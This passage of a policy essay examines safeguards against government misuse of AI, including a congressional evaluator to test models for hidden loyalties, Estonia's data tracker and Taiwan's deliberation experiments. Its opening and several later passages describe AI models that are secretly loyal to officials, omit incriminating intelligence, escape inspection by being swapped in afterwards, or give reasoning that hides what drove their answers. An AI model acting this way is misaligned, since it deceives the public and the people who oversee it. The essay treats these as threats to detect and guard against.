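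Suppose a model summarises intelligence for several departments and leaves out anything that incriminates the president's allies. If CAISI noticed, its staff would have to report the problem to the White House, and they couldn't easily warn the public because officials have told them to stop publishing reports.

The president's power over contracts, chip exports and competition law also gives developers a reason to cooperate. The foundation thinks an official wouldn't need to ask for a loyal model, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants. Testing could make this worse, because officials who examine a model closely enough to find a hidden loyalty also learn enough to suggest changes to it.

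This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on distrusting any particular president. The foundation's main example of political pressure comes from the Biden administration, whose officials pushed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. Lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The argument also applies outside the United States. British ministers could benefit from a loyal model too, and the AI Security Institute works for them. The EU's AI Office is in a somewhat better position because the European Commission, which runs it, doesn't command police or soldiers, though the Commission has political interests of its own.

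The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator, either within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, or as a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that agencies use and the commercial versions. It would check whether the models put the law ahead of any official, and it would report to Congress and publish what it could.

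The GAO is a sensible place for it because the president can't simply fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. By contrast, Trump has removed more inspectors general than all previous presidents combined, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The GAO has also investigated a president's own staff. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identified 206 people from Trump's cost-cutting team who had held positions in the Executive Office of the President.

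Developers might welcome such an evaluator because a company under pressure to add a secret loyalty could truthfully reply that Congress's testers would probably find it. That reply would help a chief executive who wanted to refuse but feared losing export licences. It would not stop one who wanted the model to be secretly loyal to them, although the tests might detect that too.

The proposed evaluator couldn't ban a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about the head of the GAO, that Congress can't give executive powers to an official whom it can remove. The evaluator could publish its findings, and Congress could then refuse to fund the model. Publicity might be enough in many cases, since a model's secret loyalty is much less useful once the army knows about it. But if the president's party controlled Congress and didn't want to know, its leaders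 could cut the evaluator's budget or ignore its reports.

Access would also be difficult, because the evaluator would need weights and training data that developers guard closely, along with the classified versions that spy agencies and the military use. It would have to repeat its tests whenever an agency changed its model or instructions, because a loyal version could replace a harmless one the day after an inspection. Congress would need to write these rights into law, and a president who wanted a loyal model would have a good reason to veto the bill, so it would be easier to pass under a president who had no such plans.

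The foundation suggests that nonprofits start testing commercial models now. Congressional offices mostly use the same versions as the public, so these tests would cover many of the models that legislators rely on. The tests wouldn't cover a special version for the Pentagon, and a developer could withdraw the deeper access that outside assessors need.

Even a perfect test for hidden loyalties would miss abuses that officials order openly and the law allows. Preventing those abuses would require limits on surveillance and someone with the authority to inspect agencies' records.

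Despite these problems, an evaluator that answers to Congress would be worth having alongside CAISI, which should keep looking for foreign sabotage and dangerous capabilities. If both could examine the same model in depth, testers whom the president couldn't dismiss could detect any loyalty it had to the president, and two separate teams could detect any loyalty it had to the developer.

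## Public access and participation in Estonia and Taiwan

Even if an AI model is tested before an agency uses it, officials can still use it to search the records of people they have no reason to investigate. Estonia tries to discourage this by logging searches of government databases and letting people see who has looked them up. Taiwan is better known for asking ordinary citizens to help decide how to regulate technology. Both have a reputation for being better prepared than most governments, and both have fairly small populations, about 1.4 million in Estonia and 23 million in Taiwan.

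### How X-Road works

Estonia doesn't keep everything it knows about a person in one place. The population register has addresses, the health system has medical records and the land register has property, each in a separate database. They exchange data through a network called X-Road, which many companies also use, according to Nortal's *Facts & Figures*. If a police officer needs a driver's address, for example, the search goes roughly like this:

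1. The officer enters the driver's personal identification code.
2. A server at the police signs and encrypts the request and sends it directly to a server at the population register.
3. The register's server checks that the police have permission to make this kind of request, and sends back the address.
4. Both servers keep a signed, time-stamped record of the exchange.
5. If the register's owner has connected it to the "data tracker", the driver can log in to the state portal and see that the police made a search.

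X-Road checks which organisation is asking, but not whether the officer has a good reason. The police have to control that themselves.

The tracker also has gaps. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that the owner of each database has to build its own link to the tracker. According to the University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, people can't see exactly which data was requested, why, or whether by an employee or an automatic system. They also have to remember to check it, which is why one student project, *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders*, set out to build a phone app that alerts them to new entries.

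### From a curious search to a fine

The health portal has its own tracker, which can show the name of the doctor or nurse who opened a record. *Mis saab, kui arstid teevad uudishimupäringuid?* (Kuutma, 2024), an article for doctors about "curiosity searches", explains how Estonia's data protection inspectorate handles complaints. If a doctor opens his daughter-in-law's records to check on her pregnancy and she finds his name in the tracker, she can ask the hospital for an explanation, which it has to give within 30 days. If she isn't satisfied, she can complain to the inspectorate. A doctor who was just curious faces misdemeanour proceedings and a fine of up to €1,600, while one who typed the wrong code usually gets a reprimand at most, as long as there is proof of the mistake.

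Actual fines can be much smaller. In August 2020 the inspectorate fined a police officer €48 for a private search of a police database (Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer*), one of the smallest of about 3,050 fines on that site. A health worker paid €56 for a similar search (Enforcement Tracker's *Health care worker*).

The tracker has also exposed misuse by people outside government. Between 24 and 27 June 2024, someone used personal identification codes to search the online land register. Some of the people affected saw the searches in their trackers and complained. The inspectorate acted quickly, issuing a reprimand on 19 September, after the data had been deleted (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade isikuandmete kaitse asjas* (2024)). In an earlier case, a private person made about 189,000 land register searches, mostly within six days, and also received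 only a reprimand (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade* (2024)). If each search was for a different person, they covered about one in seven Estonians.

Entries in the tracker can be misleading too. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes how family doctors' software automatically looked up a patient's close relatives, who then found searches they couldn't explain. These searches had no legal basis, but no doctor had chosen to make them. Kuutma describes a private clinic that could not prove for almost half a year that its staff had opened a file to prepare for an appointment. The clinic thought its booking system didn't log cancellations, but the inspectorate eventually asked the company that ran the system and learned that it did.

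### The number-plate cameras

In spring 2025 the Estonian media reported on a national network of police cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. The network had more than 200 cameras, according to ERR News' *Interior minister*. The head of the police opened an internal audit on 24 April. The inspectorate began its own investigation, and Maire Iro (2025), who works there, told a reporter that the media coverage had prompted it.

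Igor Taro, the interior minister, suspended the police's use of the cameras on 14 May. He said that caution about fundamental rights "outweighs the principle of expediency" (ERR News, *Estonian police*). No law specifically regulated the cameras, and the prime minister said that lawyers disagreed about whether the police had any legal basis for using them (NordenBladet). It is therefore safer to call the network unregulated than unlawful.

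The police audit found that officers had used the data for its intended purpose and deleted it on time, but that the police needed to give clearer reasons for their searches and assess the risks before installing cameras (ERR News' *Riigikogu rejects bill to legalize license plate recognition cameras*). The police also admitted that they had often put up a camera to deal with a particular problem and left it running without checking whether the problem still existed (ERR News' *PPA ready to reintroduce license plate recognition cameras*).

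Parliament rejected the first bill to legalise the cameras but later passed rules for them. Police must now remove a camera once the reason for it no longer applies. The inspectorate (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon) had meanwhile widened its investigation to the main police database, where it found records that should already have been archived or deleted. It ordered the police to fix this, and they did, according to its annual report, *2025 Aastaraamat*.

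### The bank statements

The second dispute was more serious. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice is an independent official who checks whether laws and public bodies respect the constitution. On 1 July 2025 the chancellor, Ülle Madise, announced that state agencies had been getting people's bank statements through a new database called the Enforcement Register, without the account holders' knowledge. Office of the Chancellor of Justice's *2024/2025 Overview of the Chancellor of Justice of Estonia Activities* (2026) sets out what was wrong:

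- The register had no statute, the regulation that an Estonian database must have before anyone uses it.
- Agencies had sent banks tens of thousands of queries between January 2024 and February 2025, under laws too vague to give them a clear right to the statements.
- Checks on whether the queries were justified were "merely formal", and nobody outside the agencies controlled how they used the register.

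The Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, committed the clearest breach. It had viewed about 2,000 full statements, although the law allowed it to see only basic account information (Via Baltica's *Estonia*).

Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that a system older than the register had worked in a similar way, and that every agency with access to it automatically got access to the register. Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access* reports that LHV, an Estonian bank, counted 1,289 unlawful views of its customers' statements over five years. LHV told the Financial Intelligence Unit that it was entitled to a contractual penalty of up to €247.5 million (LHV (2025)). That is up to about €192,000 per view, compared with the €48 paid by the police officer who searched a database for private reasons.

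The government reacted quickly once the practice was public. The unit suspended its queries. The justice minister adopted the missing statute on 8 July, a week after Madise's announcement, and four parliamentary committees interrupted their summer break for a joint meeting. In August the minister proposed requiring every agency that used the register to connect to the data tracker. Madise welcomed this but objected that the list of data agencies could see was only in the statute, which a minister can change without asking parliament, and not in the law.

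### Does logging prevent misuse?

Supporters of the tracker think it deters misuse, and Plantera makes that claim in the title of *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*. Many officials may plausibly resist looking up a neighbour because the neighbour might find out, but nobody can count the searches that didn't happen. Kuutma writes that the inspectorate gets quite a large number of complaints about health records every year, and that most of the searches were deliberate. Logging evidently doesn't deter everyone, even in a profession that knows about it.

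Logging works best at exposing misuse when one person clearly breaks the rules. In both disputes of 2025, whole agencies had treated the practice as normal, and logging didn't expose it. Reporters drew attention to the cameras, and the chancellor investigated the bank queries. Account holders couldn't have found those queries themselves, because the tracker didn't show them. Even if it had, an entry for a lawful-looking request from a state agency might not have worried many people.

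Some surveillance has to stay secret for a while, so a tracker can't cover it. Madise's office therefore inspects the files of the police, prisons and intelligence services. In its latest round of inspections, the office found that every intelligence operation it checked had the required authorisation, but that officers at two police stations had put the wrong person under surveillance.

The office also looks at how agencies use AI. Since 2020 Estonia's unemployment fund has used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely someone is to find work. In 2024 Madise and her advisers visited several of the fund's offices to watch counsellors use it. The counsellors make the final decision and see the ten factors that most affect a person's prospects, whereas Dutch officials reviewing childcare benefits saw a risk score without the reasons. She found the model lawful but recommended that the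 fund tell the public more about it.

### vTaiwan

Taiwan's best-known experiment in online participation is vTaiwan, which volunteers started in 2014 with the government's support. Longterm Wiki describes four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. In the opinion stage, anyone can write short statements about an issue on a website called Pol.is and vote on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which removes most opportunities for insults. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that are popular in several groups. Officials, companies and citizens then discuss those statements in person, and a ministry may turn the result into a bill or regulation.

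This worked well in the 2015 debate over Uber. People who disagreed about whether Uber should be in Taiwan could still agree that its drivers needed proper insurance, and the government used points like this in new rules for app-based taxis. By 2018 vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues, and its organisers said that about 80% had led to some government action, though that can fall well short of adopting a recommendation. No law required ministries to bring issues to vTaiwan or follow its conclusions, and they used it much less in later years. Join, a government petition site, does create a small duty, because the responsible ministry has to reply to any petition that gets 5,000 signatures.

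### The 2024 citizens' assembly

Anyone could join vTaiwan, so it tended to attract people who already cared about an issue. In March 2024 Taiwan's government tried a different method to discuss deepfakes, false information and other deceptive content online. Organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid responses (less than 1%). They chose respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and also recruited people who worked in digital industries.

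On 23 March, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 groups of about ten. Software managed their speaking time and prompted quieter participants to speak. Participants had a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and asked eight experts questions. Participedia reports that 436 people completed surveys both before and after the discussion.

Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said the group mirrored Taiwan's population, including by education. The ministry's own figures don't support this. About 88% of the participants had a college or postgraduate degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of about 54%. People with little experience of the internet, who may be easier to deceive online, therefore had little say.

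Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* gives the results, including these:

| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| The government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms the integrity of information | 85.5% | −4.4 |
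| The government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until someone fixes them | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The discussion clearly changed some minds, especially about algorithms. But most proposals had very high support from the start, which does little to help a minister choose between them. For example, 85.3% thought platforms should have the main responsibility for the integrity of information and 86.2% thought the government should, so at least 71% agreed with both.

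In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that bans fraudulent adverts on online platforms and requires adverts to disclose deepfakes of people. The ministry had said that the draft matched what the public wanted, which is a weaker claim than saying the assembly caused it. Labelling AI-generated content was popular with the participants, so the law reflected their views on that point. The ministry didn't mention any provision in the draft for suspending AI systems or creating a citizens' group. It called the participants' opinions "important references" for policy, which left it free to ignore them.

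The assembly is also limited as evidence about state power, because the ministry chose the topic and asked mostly about platforms. Ministers have an interest in learning whether voters want to fine technology companies, but they might be less willing to ask 447 randomly selected citizens whether the police should have access to everyone's phone locations.

### What other countries could copy

The technology is the easiest part to copy. A joint Estonian and Finnish body maintains X-Road's core software, and anyone can download it for free, according to Nortal. But a larger country would have many more databases to connect, and the United States would need the cooperation of 50 states as well as federal agencies. Even then, the logs would miss a lot, including phone locations that agencies buy from data brokers, which don't come from a government register. An American tracker could have told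 people that the tax agency had given their address to ICE, but probably only after ICE had it.

Citizens' assemblies don't need to grow with the population. A random sample of 447 people is about as precise for 330 million people as for 23 million, although it would include very few members of small minorities. Getting a representative group to answer is harder. Taiwan sent its invitations from 111, an official number for government messages, but more than 99% of recipients didn't give a valid response. In a country where people trust the government less, many might take the text for a scam. Taking part could increase trust, since the share of participants who trusted Taiwan's digital ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%. But the participants had been willing to spend a Saturday afternoon on the assembly, so the result may not apply to people who are less willing to take part.

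Legal duties are harder to copy because they restrict the people who would have to introduce them. Madise could investigate the bank queries because she had a right to information from the agencies and didn't work for any of them. Only a court can remove an Estonian chancellor, whereas President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one month. Keeping databases separate also requires legal protection. The Financial Intelligence Unit wants to combine data from several registers to look for signs of money laundering, which would undo part of X-Road's design. Madise warns that nobody has properly assessed the risks.

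Institutional culture is probably the hardest of all to transfer, and Estonia's is mixed. In ERR News' *Former justice chancellor* (2025), one of Madise's predecessors calls the police's handling of the cameras "a cultural problem" and recalls raising the same issues in parliament between 2002 and 2007. Lauri Läänemets, a former interior minister, said he would have kept the cameras running even without a law, because he believed public safety justified them (ERR News' *Former interior minister would not have suspended license plate camera use*). Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) describes ministries pushing for more security and efficiency, sometimes without enough openness, while courts and oversight bodies act as safeguards.

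Still, Estonian officials responded to criticism much better than Australian officials did over Robodebt. Taro switched off a system that the police found useful, about three weeks after the audit began and without waiting for a court order. By contrast, the Australian scheme continued for almost three years after the press exposed it. This is good evidence that a culture of admitting mistakes can limit the damage, though that culture didn't prevent five years of unlawful access to bank statements.

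A data tracker depends on that culture because somebody has to act on what people find in the tracker. Even if Uyghurs in Xinjiang could have seen every police search of their files, they would have had nobody to complain to.

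## What governments would need, and what it could cost

Most safeguards against the misuse of AI, like Estonia's data tracker, work only alongside others. A log does little good if nobody has the right to read it, and an inspector needs a law that makes clear what is forbidden.

Two American lists from 2026 cover most of what governments would need. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends specific measures, mainly for military, intelligence and police work. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) mostly set out questions for other lawyers to answer. They expect AI to strengthen the president and weaken Congress and the courts unless somebody plans for it.

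### Staff and records

Congress had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding them in 1995. Forethought wants Congress to bring the office back and to recruit more technical experts through fellowships. If an agency claimed its model couldn't identify individuals, a committee could check that claim with the office's help, without relying on the agency or the model's vendor. Like CAISI, the office would struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a Congress that disliked its advice could close it again.

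Companies often can't see how officials use their models, because many government contracts forbid them to keep any data. Forethought therefore proposes that agencies log their use of AI and that the law treat the logs as federal records, which officials can't simply delete. Other AI systems would search the logs for suspicious behaviour and alert a congressional committee or a special court. The logs would preserve an agency's instructions to its AI even if no official had written a memo. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, so the logs would also have to record what the model did, such as which files it opened. If the monitoring systems raised too many false alarms, people would learn to ignore them.

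### Limits and overseers

The American rules on autonomous weapons come from a Defense Department directive, which the department could cancel at any time. Forethought wants Congress to put limits into law, such as a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command, or a requirement that several people approve its use. It suggests adding such limits to the annual defence and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass those. Clear limits would also make it much safer for a contract with an AI company to allow "all lawful uses".

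Laws still need interpreting, and the Australian officials behind Robodebt showed how easily a department can find a legal opinion that supports its plans. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the rest of the executive branch on what the law allows. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform to keep biased opinions from being used to approve harmful uses of AI. Training models to follow the law would help only if they could recognise a bad legal opinion.

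An overseer needs enough access to know what the executive is doing and enough independence to report it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it is getting harder to have both, because the Supreme Court increasingly favours presidential control of the whole executive branch. Forethought would have the GAO audit more of the AI that national security agencies use, which fits well with the proposal for an evaluator that answers to Congress. Both would depend on Congress's interest in oversight. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have an obvious reason to investigate this administration, but they may be less interested in investigating a president of their own party.

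### Speed

Judges can protect people best by stopping officials before they act. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI could take action against thousands of people before a court can intervene, leaving those people to seek compensation afterwards. This can happen even without advanced AI, as it did when ICE got addresses from the tax agency.

They ask whether the government's AI could obey court orders automatically, or send live reports to a congressional committee. A judge could then halt every copy of a model within seconds. But a mistaken or forged ruling could shut down a benefits system just as fast. Requiring a delay between an AI's decision and any action against a person would be cruder but probably safer, except in emergencies.

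Courts might also use AI to keep up. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence* describes how Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has used AI for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in a law. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who wrote it, don't mind judges choosing their own tools, but they worry about one company's product spreading through the courts. If the judge and the government's lawyers consulted the same model, for example, it could mislead both in the same way.

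### Refusing, reporting and suing

American officials who refuse to break the law have some protection against dismissal, and those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. AI agents don't have these incentives to obey the law. Developers will also build them to keep the government's secrets, whereas the public learned of the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because somebody reported it. O'Keefe and colleagues think officials may therefore give AI their most controversial work.

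Forethought wants staff in national security agencies to be free to take their concerns to Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could let them do so anonymously, and whether the government's AI could report abuses itself. Protecting human whistleblowers helps only while humans see the work. An AI could report its users by mistake, or because somebody had planted false evidence.

AI companies' employees could also refuse to take part. Forethought suggests that researchers pledge to boycott certain uses of their work. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945. The federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. AI researchers probably have some leverage, given their high salaries, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but only as long as their employers need them.

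For the public, Forethought proposes a watchdog that would track government AI purchases and regularly request the records under freedom of information law. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether people should be able to sue the federal government for money when its AI violates their rights. That would encourage victims to bring cases and agencies to be careful. But agencies can withhold classified records, and people can't sue over a system they have never heard of. Lawsuits are also slow, and The Pioneer's *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India* argues that automated harm grows much faster than courts can correct it.

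### An example: scoring visa holders' posts

In early 2025 the US government reportedly started using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke", according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. Suppose that an immigration agency wants a model to score the posts of a million visa holders, and that the law lets the agency look for threats of violence but forbids it to penalise political opinions.

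A political appointee could tell the model to give higher scores to people who call for protests against the government. If the agency has to log its instructions to the model, a GAO auditor can find that instruction. A more careful appointee might leave the instructions alone and train the model on examples in which protesters always score highly. The auditor would then need technical staff to test the model with pairs of posts that are equally angry but politically opposed. If the government's critics consistently score higher, the agency would need to explain why.

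The model could also make far too many mistakes. Suppose 200 of the million visa holders are really planning violence, and the model flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 200 × 90% = 180
- False flags: 999,800 × 1% = 9,998
- Share of flags that are false: 9,998 ÷ 10,178 = 98%

The agency could truthfully tell Congress that its model was 99% accurate, because it classified 989,982 people correctly. But an independent reviewer who checked 200 of the flagged cases at random would find about 196 mistakes. Visa holders could also expose these mistakes if the agency had to tell them about their scores and wait a month before cancelling a visa. Without outside checks, the agency might never notice them, because people it has sent home can't prove what they would have done.

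A year later, officials add five million citizens who often reply to visa holders' posts. This requires no new purchase, so a purchasing review wouldn't catch it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress can stop agencies from using AI for purposes it hasn't authorised. One way would be to name the permitted group in the law and monitor the logs, so that a committee would notice a jump from one million people to six million. An employee might report it even sooner. If the programme also had an expiry date, the agency would have to justify the programme's growth to Congress, which might still approve it.

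All this would be much harder if an intelligence agency ran the system. Privacy International found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules, and suspects that most other countries' agencies have similar freedom.

### Do readiness rankings reward restraint?

The best-known ranking of governments' preparedness is the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the 2024 edition measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure each made up a third of the score. A country could therefore do well largely because it had good technology companies and fast internet.

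The 2025 edition of the index assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* describes this as a far-reaching change. But three of the index's six categories (infrastructure, public sector adoption, and development and diffusion) mainly reward building or using AI. The governance and resilience categories come closer to rewarding restraint.

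The remaining category is policy capacity, which Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, describes as the ability to design and carry out AI policies that fit a clear national vision. Egypt scored a perfect 100, as did Britain, Serbia and Australia, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Egypt's government imprisons many of its critics. Its score may well be accurate, because an authoritarian government can be very good at carrying out its policies, but the score isn't evidence that anyone could stop a harmful policy.

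The index gives some credit for restraint. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* reports that high-scoring countries tend to have accountability structures and rights-based frameworks. But readers can't tell from the overall score whether it comes from those safeguards or from datacentres. The 2020 edition was clearer because it rated "responsible use" separately from readiness, as Biometric Update's *National ambitions dodgy AI policy and deployment* describes.

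Some other assessments pay more attention to safeguards. UNESCO's includes a country's laws, but taking part doesn't mean a country has passed. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* lists Cuba and Saudi Arabia among the participants. The Global Index on Responsible AI found credible evidence of government misuse in 35 of 135 countries, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The real number is probably higher, since misuse is harder to discover in countries without a free press.

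A better measure of restraint would be how often courts, auditors or regulators had stopped a government's AI system, how long they took, and whether the government obeyed. The Netherlands would gain points for the SyRI ruling but lose many more for the childcare benefits scandal. A country where nobody dares to sue would have no cases, so the index would have to treat an empty record as a bad sign.

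### States that are too strong or too weak

Most of the capacities on these lists would also make some part of the state more powerful. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to protect people and one too strong for them to control. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI as capable as skilled professionals could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

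A state could become too strong because AI makes it cheap to enforce every rule every time. Many laws are tolerable only because the police overlook small violations. In 2022, Tesla had to recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Automation also tends to move decisions from many officials to the few people who control the system.

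The state could become too weak if people and companies adopted AI faster than the government did. They could use it to hide money in structures too complicated for tax inspectors, create false identities, or overwhelm agencies with activity from billions of AI agents. Bullock and colleagues therefore don't want governments to avoid AI. They point out that the US tax agency automatically audits many low-income people because their tax returns are simple. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

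The corridor is hard to use as a guide because a state can be too strong in some areas and too weak in others. American officials can find an anonymous critic's home without a warrant, yet the government struggles to pay the people who test AI models. Which public bodies have capacity matters more than how much the state has overall. Bullock and colleagues might accept this, since they want society's power to grow along with the state's, partly through privacy technology and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions.

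### Could some technologies require mass surveillance?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most serious argument for a much stronger state. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use one whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world.

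His hypothesis is that technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most important problems between states.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

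Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change the motives of every dangerous person, so he considers much more effective policing. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He puts the cost at $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's output. At that rate, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He also argues that governments might have to build such a system in advance, because building it would take years and the warning might come only days before a disaster.

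Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the surveillance would be worth it overall. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He warns that even an unused system would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and by limiting officials to the information they need.

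The surveillance system could itself cause a catastrophe. China detained vast numbers of people in Xinjiang with far cruder technology, and a government that inherited the tags could find its opponents before they organised. Bostrom answers that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but its safeguards would have to survive the next panic, when a frightened parliament could quickly repeal them.

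Narrower measures seem much better value. Bostrom himself suggests starting with the most dangerous fields, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. That would mean monitoring a few suppliers rather than the whole world. This approach wouldn't stop a weapon made from household materials, but nobody has yet found one that could destroy a city.

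### Preparing for harm instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, would rather make society better at withstanding harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call this resilience and divide it into four kinds of policy:

1. Strengthen the foundations of democracy, such as the free press.
2. Build the knowledge and institutions that other defences need, including technical expertise in government.
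3. Adopt measures that help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Spread power more widely, by encouraging open models and having several regulators instead of one.

One objection to restricting powerful AI to a few companies is that a single leaked model or shared flaw could then do enormous damage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and needs an unusually good justification: it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't be responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The Commerce Department's action against Claude Fable 5 seems to have had all three. It restricted Anthropic and its customers over what somebody might do with the model, without published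 criteria or a new law.

Resilience takes time to build, and there may not be enough. Hospitals, schools and power grids are slow to improve their security, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for these organisations to adopt AI. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and concludes that preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track". That looks optimistic given how quickly models have improved in the British institute's hacking tests. *AI is not normal technology* adds that AI's effects could be gradual at first and then speed up.

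Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the fourth kind of policy could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course. The other three kinds are much easier to support because they would help whether AI progressed quickly or slowly, but these policies need competent agencies, funding and cooperation from many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that American governments find drastic orders tempting because they are bad at this ordinary work.

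### When the remedies concentrate power

Safeguards can slow down useful work as well as abuses. Forethought takes this drawback seriously because a democracy that falls far behind its rivals may not survive, and its protections would be lost with it. Narayanan and Kapoor see dangers both in adopting AI too quickly and in waiting too long. New York City introduced a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, but a government that delays may leave its basic functions to less accountable private companies.

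A more serious drawback is that a remedy could strengthen the people it was supposed to restrain. A president who wants obedient AI would gain much more from controlling a regulator that can block every new model than from controlling an auditor that can only inspect and publish its findings, though the auditor would also have less power to stop a dangerous release. Splitting powers between several bodies would help, but a company or agency might then wait months for all of them to agree.

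Even records of AI use can be dangerous. If Congress required every agency to keep complete logs of how its staff use AI, a president planning something illegal could search them for officials who had asked a model whether an order was lawful. The president could then dismiss them before they could refuse. Congress could reduce this risk by storing the logs outside the president's control and requiring a judge's approval to search them for a named official.
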